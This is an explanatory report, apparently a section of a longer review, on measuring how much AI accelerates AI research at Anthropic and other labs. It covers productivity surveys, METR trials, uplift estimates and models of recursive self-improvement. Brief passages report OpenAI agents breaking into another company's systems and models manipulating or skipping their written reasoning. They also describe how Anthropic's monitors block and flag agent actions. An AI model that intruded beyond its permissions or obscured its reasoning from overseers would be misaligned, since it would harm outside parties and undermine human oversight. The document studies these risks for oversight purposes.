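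In March, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that it was hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys in earlier research. METR's later outside assessment found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The multiples cover different periods, but they fall from eight to four to two as the measures get closer to actual progress.

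According to the June report, Anthropic tests every new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, so the newer model is better than people at this task.

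If the original code took an hour, Opus 4 would cut that to 20 minutes and Mythos Preview to a little over one minute. Mythos Preview's speed-up is about 17 times as large as Opus 4's, but it saves only about 19 more minutes. The speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up. Experts have usually already done a lot of work on the code for training a leading model. AlphaEvolve's improvement to part of Gemini's training code shortened the whole run by only 1%.

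### Choosing the next step

In the June report, Anthropic also compared Claude's judgment with that of its researchers. It found 129 moments in researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn and later recovered. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the proposal with what the researcher did. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

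Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher chose badly, so beating the researcher was easier than usual. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If a share f of a researcher's decisions are weak, Mythos Preview would win about 0.64f + 0.20(1 − f) of the time. This exceeds half only if f is above 68%, and few working researchers probably choose badly that often. The model could still be useful as a second opinion, because a researcher can ignore its bad suggestions.

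Claude has improved quickly at open-ended tasks where somebody else has set the goal. By Anthropic's count, its success rate on the most open-ended ones reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude model again judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. It was already clear that the crashes had to stop, but Claude had to find its own method. It tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two or three days.

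Anthropic argues that higher-level judgment may matter less than people think, because ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If Claude can do nearly all of that work, each researcher can direct far more of it. The argument is plausible for fixing what breaks. But if a lab can produce a hundred promising changes a week and has the compute to test only some of them at full size, choosing well among them becomes more valuable. Anthropic reports something like this among its own staff, who now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

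### Agents study how to supervise a stronger model

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents ran an open-ended research project from start to finish. They worked on a problem in AI safety. Once AI systems surpass the people who train them, those people may be unable to tell which of the system's answers are right. Researchers can study this in advance by using a weak model in place of the people:

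1. The weak model labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. A stronger model trains on those labels.
3. Researchers test the stronger model. If it has copied its teacher's mistakes, it will do no better than the teacher. If it has used its own knowledge to see past them, it will do better.

The aim is to find a way of training that makes the second outcome more likely. Progress has a natural scale. The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

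(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that recovers half the gap gives the strong model a score of 70%.

Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23% of the gap, equivalent to a score of 64.6% in this example. The Claude agents recovered 97%, equivalent to 79.4%. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment themselves, shared their findings with other agents working at the same time, and built on the results. Altogether they worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour.

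If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents worked ten times as many hours in total. So the result doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work is worth more than a researcher's. A company may not care, because it can start more agents whenever it has the compute, and at $22.50 an hour they are cheaper than its staff.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. This was a large part of the research, because it turned a vague worry about the future into a number that a computer could calculate. Agents could then test one idea after another and keep whatever scored best. Agents working this way could not start on a danger that nobody had noticed, because there would be no score for it.

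The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This may be partly because a search that keeps the highest score tends to find methods that suit the particular models and data in the test. Human researchers also find that methods fail at larger scale, so the problem isn't unique to agents. But the failure to transfer removes much of the result's practical value, because the large models are the ones people will have trouble supervising.

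Agents did much worse on a test of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover something as good as a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing the technique. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gain, even though they used thousands of dollars' worth of graphics processor time on experiments.

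Both projects had a score to aim at, so the difference more likely comes from what the agents had to compete against. The agents in Anthropic's experiment had to beat a week's work by two people, while those in the other had to match an idea that was published because it worked well, out of all the ideas researchers around the world had tried. The second test covers just one technique so far, and others may be easier to match.

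### Safety as a reason to automate

Anthropic's supervision experiment supports one of the companies' main reasons for automating research. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, and it could help build defenses against dangerous AI. Pachocki wrote in a September essay that the need for defensive systems was the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

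Kahn finds this circular, because the proposed protection against powerful AI is more powerful AI. It isn't circular if others will build dangerous systems anyway, since defenders would then need good systems of their own. But the argument is weaker for a leading AI company, whose own models are among the dangers. OpenAI had learned this in July, when its agents broke into another company's systems and it paused part of its training.

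Pachocki also gave a reason to go more slowly. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading the reasoning they write as they work. He reported that advanced models can manipulate this text, and can sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing any, so the check is becoming less reliable. If the same models do the safety research, people may understand less about how the models reached their conclusions when those conclusions matter most. Anthropic likewise says it is least certain about what would happen to safety if AI systems built their own successors. The rare faults in today's models could become more common and harder to understand with each generation.

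### Who leads the work

In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which comes closer to measuring who does the research. It uses Epoch AI's automation scale from 0 to 5. The shares below are for August 2026. The figure for level 3 follows from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher.

| Level | Claude's part in the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
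|---|---|---|
| 5 | Does the task with no human involvement | None |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises | About 26% |
| 3 | Collaborates with a person | At least 64% |
| 0 to 2 | Assists, or takes no part | Less than 10% |

In February the share at level 4 had been below 1%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, to produce its figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

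Some of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the cut-off at level 4 rather than a sudden change in ability. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a small improvement would have moved them all past it. At least 64% of the work is now at level 3, so the share could jump again, or it could stall if the remaining work needs a kind of judgment that Claude lacks.

The share also depends on whether one counts kinds of task or researchers' time. If Claude led 26 of a laboratory's 100 kinds of task, but these were quick ones that took up 5% of its researchers' time, handing them over would save at most that 5%. A Claude model also did the rating, so any tendency to overrate Claude would raise the result. 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, notes that an outside check would need a method common to all companies, and a third party or another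 company's model to test the rating model.

Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its agents. About 30,000 were active at the same time on its most heavily used internal platform. A monitoring system examines agents' actions before they happen and can block them. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about 0.002%. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and a person reviews the 50 or so with the highest priority. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many deliberately planted faults it catches.

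The third measurement, of compute, covered one week in July. Safety research received 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and 12% of the compute used for the part of that work that AI led. The company points out that safety research often needs less compute than training a large model. The 6% could therefore support much more than 6% of the researchers. The higher figure for AI-led work suggests that Anthropic puts some of its automation toward safety, though most of it still goes elsewhere.

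### Google and Meta

Some company statements about self-improvement use a much looser standard than Anthropic's level 5. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening. OpenAI said in early 2026 that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself. By that standard, Google DeepMind had already achieved self-improvement in 2025, when AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on.

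Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away, which is close to OpenAI's date. But the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 23* describes Hassabis as more interested in using AI for scientific discovery than in coding and self-improvement, and suggests this may be one reason the company seems to be falling behind. Work on scientific discovery can also improve AI development, even when that isn't its main purpose. AlphaEvolve, for example, uses the same search to work on open problems in mathematics and to speed up Google's chips.

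In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly so far. He gave no measurements, so it is hard to tell whether he meant more than engineers using AI to write code. Employees of Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic later signed a public statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The 1,386 signatories from such companies asked the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace.

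## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research (2025–November 2026)

Agent-hours and lines of code measure how much work AI does inside a laboratory, but not how much sooner the research gets done. The most direct way to measure the speedup is to randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, then time them on every task. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster.

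### A trial with real work

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the trial:

1. Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, in an open-source project. They had worked on these projects for five years on average.
2. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it.
3. The researchers flipped a simulated coin for each job. On heads, say, the developer could use any AI tool or none, and on tails they had to work without AI.
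4. The developer did the job and reported the time, including any corrections after another programmer's review.

Listing the jobs before the coin flip keeps the comparison fair, because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one job into three. A researcher who counted lines of code or finished jobs would mistake these changes for higher productivity.

The developers completed 246 jobs of about two hours each, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

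This was a hard setting for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, their maintainers had strict standards, and the developers already knew the code well. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

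Even these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

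METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not say how much more. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that programmers have since replaced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had one of about 12 hours.

### Speed and value

The trial's more lasting finding is that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The usual question, how much faster AI makes them, is also flawed because they will probably think of the jobs they did with AI, including some they would never have done by hand.

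Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she spends 35 of them on analysis that would have taken 50 hours without it, and the other five building a data dashboard that would have taken 70. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so her speed has tripled. But without AI, she would have skipped the dashboard and done 40 hours of analysis. If the dashboard is worth only as much to her project as six hours of analysis, her week's work is worth 56 hours of analysis instead of 40, or 1.4 times as much.

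Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on which of three questions about value they were answering. They thought the figure for value had been 1.3 times a year earlier and would be 2.5 times a year later.

The value figures may still be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample may also be unusual, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

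Anthropic's March poll, which had a median of 4 times, raises the same doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read strictly, this figure means Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have technical staff who did everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times as fast. The essay calls that very unlikely.

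### Working backwards from the code

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried in mid-2026 to estimate labor uplift without asking anybody how they felt. Labor uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher gets done. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code, and used a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

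Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumed it was half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The formula uses an assumed value for the elasticity of substitution, which is how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and writing. Kwa tried different values and found that they hardly changed the answer.

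| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 (code is a good substitute) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which also frees a lot of their time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

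The estimate is more sensitive to the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long, near the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4 times rather than eight. Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered labor uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, or build things that are barely useful.

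However, Kwa also assumed that AI helped only with code, which lowers the result. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the result would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate was about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with the modelling.

A laboratory with a labor uplift of 2.5 progresses less than 2.5 times as fast, because its experiments still need compute. Kwa cites a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, that the overall speed-up equals labor uplift raised to the power 0.55 when compute stays the same. By this estimate, a labor uplift of 2.83 would make research about 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

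### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied the pace of progress itself, using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about 15 of its staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, saw training measurements and benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its AI for free during the work.

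The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
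| Other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If the index used to gain 10 points a year, by the main analysis it now gains 19. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the wider range in the second row depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a set of tasks two years ago, 80% last year and 90% now. Progress has slowed if the tasks solved since last year are only a little harder than the rest, and sped up if they are much harder. METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of tasks that its models fail, which makes the top of the scale harder to calibrate.

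METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first reason would make the doubling partly an illusion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. The later, unreleased models stayed on the steeper trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

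Based on the index and the other evidence they had seen, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3x or 3x.

### How much of it comes from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

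The 80% is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to write, and with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

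Anthropic's staff also told METR, in informal Slack polls that they answered with emoji, that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain at the desk and a doubled pace for the company are not necessarily in conflict, however, and Cotra argues that the second requires something close to the first:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
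2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, tripling the pace takes 3², or nine, times the labor.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so after some months of fast progress it takes still more labor to keep up the pace.

Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast, which gives a labor uplift of between 4 and 9. She settles on roughly 10 after the third step. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of only about 3.5 produces the same doubling. This threefold difference comes almost entirely from the choice of model, because nobody has measured labor uplift directly at any AI company. I'm wary of treating the match between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 as confirmation, since people in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI helped.

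### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published report also omits most of METR's reasons for the 80% figure.

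Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a rival would like to know which bottlenecks Anthropic had found. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

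In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3.

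METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

### Tests of research taste

Choosing good experiments is part of research taste, which *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* tests the last two skills on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model decides what to try, a separate coding agent that never changes runs the experiment, and the model uses the results to plan the next one. The model can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

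The measure of taste is how much compute the model needs to match the best of at least two human experts on each problem. A model that needs half the compute counts as having twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before then.

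The final results on the same problems show no such acceleration. Both findings can be true because progress often slows as research goes on. Suppose an expert reaches 75 points after 17 hours of compute and needs all 40 hours to reach 80. A model that reaches 80 points in 17 hours is about 2.3 times as efficient, even if its final score is only 84. That saving would matter to a company short of compute, but a company that wants the best possible result would gain four points.

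Models did much worse on TASTE, a test of judgment about AI safety research. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to rate them. Models have to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at a low one.

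With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence that it has any taste of this kind.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested how well models make an even earlier choice about what to research. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with research published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did far less well at matching specific approaches. This is a harsh test of originality, because a good idea that nobody published that year counts as a miss.

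### Why the tests disagree

In TasteVal, the model works on a problem somebody else has chosen, and it can change course because a bad guess soon produces a bad result. In TASTE, it has to judge a proposal before anyone has run an experiment. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on the kind of work in TasteVal, because a computer scores it. They have much less to train on for the kind of judgment in TASTE, where even experienced researchers hardly agreed at first and had to discuss their ratings.

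Results also depend on the standard of comparison. TasteVal gives credit for a strange experiment if it works, while TASTE gives credit for agreeing with people, who may be wrong. In Anthropic's comparison of next steps, Mythos Preview won 64% of the time against researchers' weak choices and about 20% against their strong ones.

Models seem to be good at searching for an answer once they have a problem and a way to score answers, but nobody has shown that they are good at choosing the problem.

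### Work without clear answers

METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how far the findings apply to messier work. Anthropic might be improving twice as fast as before at tasks with a known answer but no faster at planning a research programme, and no public index would show the difference. METR also gave no separate figures for each stage of training a model, and nobody has published a comparable outside assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

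A better trial could settle part of this. METR has considered assigning people, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI, which would stop participants from keeping their favourite tasks out of the experiment. But running such a trial would set an AI company back against its competitors. If its researchers do produce four times as much with AI, the company would lose three-quarters of a month's output for each one who spent a month without it.

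## Whether the speed-up feeds on itself (2014–2026)

A laboratory that has doubled its pace may speed up again, hold steady, or slow down once it has used up the easy improvements. Good's 1965 argument took the first outcome for granted. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the outcome depend on a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. Once a system does most of its own development, optimization power grows with the system's ability. Ability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays the same, but progress slows if recalcitrance rises fast enough. Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level, but no way to measure it.

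### The growth model

Economists already had a formula with the same two parts, which goes back to a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are among those who apply it to AI. A common version is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of software. If A doubles, a developer can get the same ability from half the compute.
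- R is research input, the amount of research work going on at a given time.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. At λ = 1, twice the research gives twice the pace. The value is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.
- c is a constant that sets the units.

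If AI takes over the research, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as A grows only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

In the table, λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 0.79 times as long at r = 1.5 and 1.35 times as long at r = 0.7.

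| Doubling of A | r = 1.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.8 months | 8.1 months |
| Third | 3.8 months | 10.9 months |
| Fifth | 2.4 months | 19.7 months |
| Tenth | 3 weeks | 7.2 years |
| Total for all ten | 26 months | 27 years |

At r = 1.5 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 29 months, at which point A is infinite. Real development would hit limits long before that. The twentieth doubling would take about two days, but a developer has to train a new model to benefit from most improvements, and that takes weeks or months. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training it is good at, until the remaining parts account for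 nearly all the cost.

If r is below 1, an acceleration can't keep itself going, but it can still produce a dramatic spurt. Suppose r is 0.7 and automation multiplies research input by ten overnight. The first doubling of software efficiency now takes 18 days instead of six months. The pace then declines, but it takes about 16 months to fall back to its old level, and by then the software is over 200 times as efficient. At the old pace, it would have become about six times as efficient.

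### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past progress without knowing λ or β. If software has been improving at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have exactly offset ideas getting harder to find. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts software growth at 0.92 a year and research growth at 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale. That means AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates:

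| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, a later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1. The data are also poor. The later estimate for computer vision and the one for language models come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measures research by the number of published papers. This count misses ideas from other fields. For instance, language models use a kind of connection between layers that was inspired by work on computer vision.

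Software progress is even harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With Tadepalli's figure for research growth, r could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 4.5 within that interval alone.

Some of the measured progress may also have depended on larger training runs. In one experiment, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in small training runs, but 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute would not get this growing benefit. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson calls it a key point of dispute whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. A million AI researchers won't help much if they need a huge training run to discover that an idea works. However, Epoch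 AI notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

### Experiments need compute

The main objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is that AI research is largely experimental, and a laboratory can't run more experiments just because it has more researchers to think of them. The calculation so far leaves out this limit, because it assumes that research grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers.

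How serious it is depends on how well labor can replace compute. One common assumption is the Cobb-Douglas formula:

R = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

K is compute for experiments, L is labor from people and AI, and ε is the share that compute contributes. Ho and Whitfill estimate ε at about two-thirds, because they think AI companies spend about that share of their research budgets on compute. Doubling labor alone then raises research by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Adding labor can still raise research without limit, but r has to exceed 3 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate, and all the central estimates in the table are well below 3.

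In a stricter model, extra labor eventually stops helping. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, uses this formula:

pace of software progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how replaceable compute is. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas with equal shares, and below zero the pace has a ceiling. The table keeps compute fixed at today's level.

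| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

Economists' estimates for other industries mostly lie between −1.2 and −0.15. One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to about −0.4. If AI research resembled manufacturing, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could speed it up less than sixfold.

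Forethought gives several reasons to think it doesn't. Studies of factories typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital changes by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Cleverer researchers can stop bad experiments early or learn the same things from smaller ones. Experiments also need less compute as software improves, so the same amount of compute can run more of them.

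A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that these will keep needing a lot of compute because the models keep growing. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world had enough compute to run fell over the previous ten years, yet software progress did not slow. This is a good point, though the number of researchers rose sharply over the same years and may have made up for the drop in experiments. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

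Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily labor can replace compute in AI research itself, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 when labor can readily replace compute and below 1 when a fixed amount of compute limits how much more labor can achieve.

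The estimate depended on whether the companies were counted as buying compute or experiments near the size of their largest models. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggested that labor and compute could easily replace each other. But if the companies were really buying large experiments, the price of each one was rising faster than wages, and they kept buying them anyway. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, effectively zero, which would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

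The data can't show which result is right, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The second result is especially vulnerable because that assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

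### Amdahl's law and the work left to people

Compute is one possible bottleneck, and the work that AI can't do is another. The earlier example in which automating 80% of a project made it at most five times as fast is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer brings less and less benefit:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

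Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1 / (0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3 times as fast. If AI did that 90% instantly, the project would still go only ten times as fast.

Amdahl's law gives the limit for a fixed p, but the limit rises if AI keeps taking over tasks. Tadepalli estimates how quickly by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks METR uses. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people start with 20% of the work, two doublings would cut their share to 8% and then 3%, and raise the limit from 5 to about 12 and then 31.

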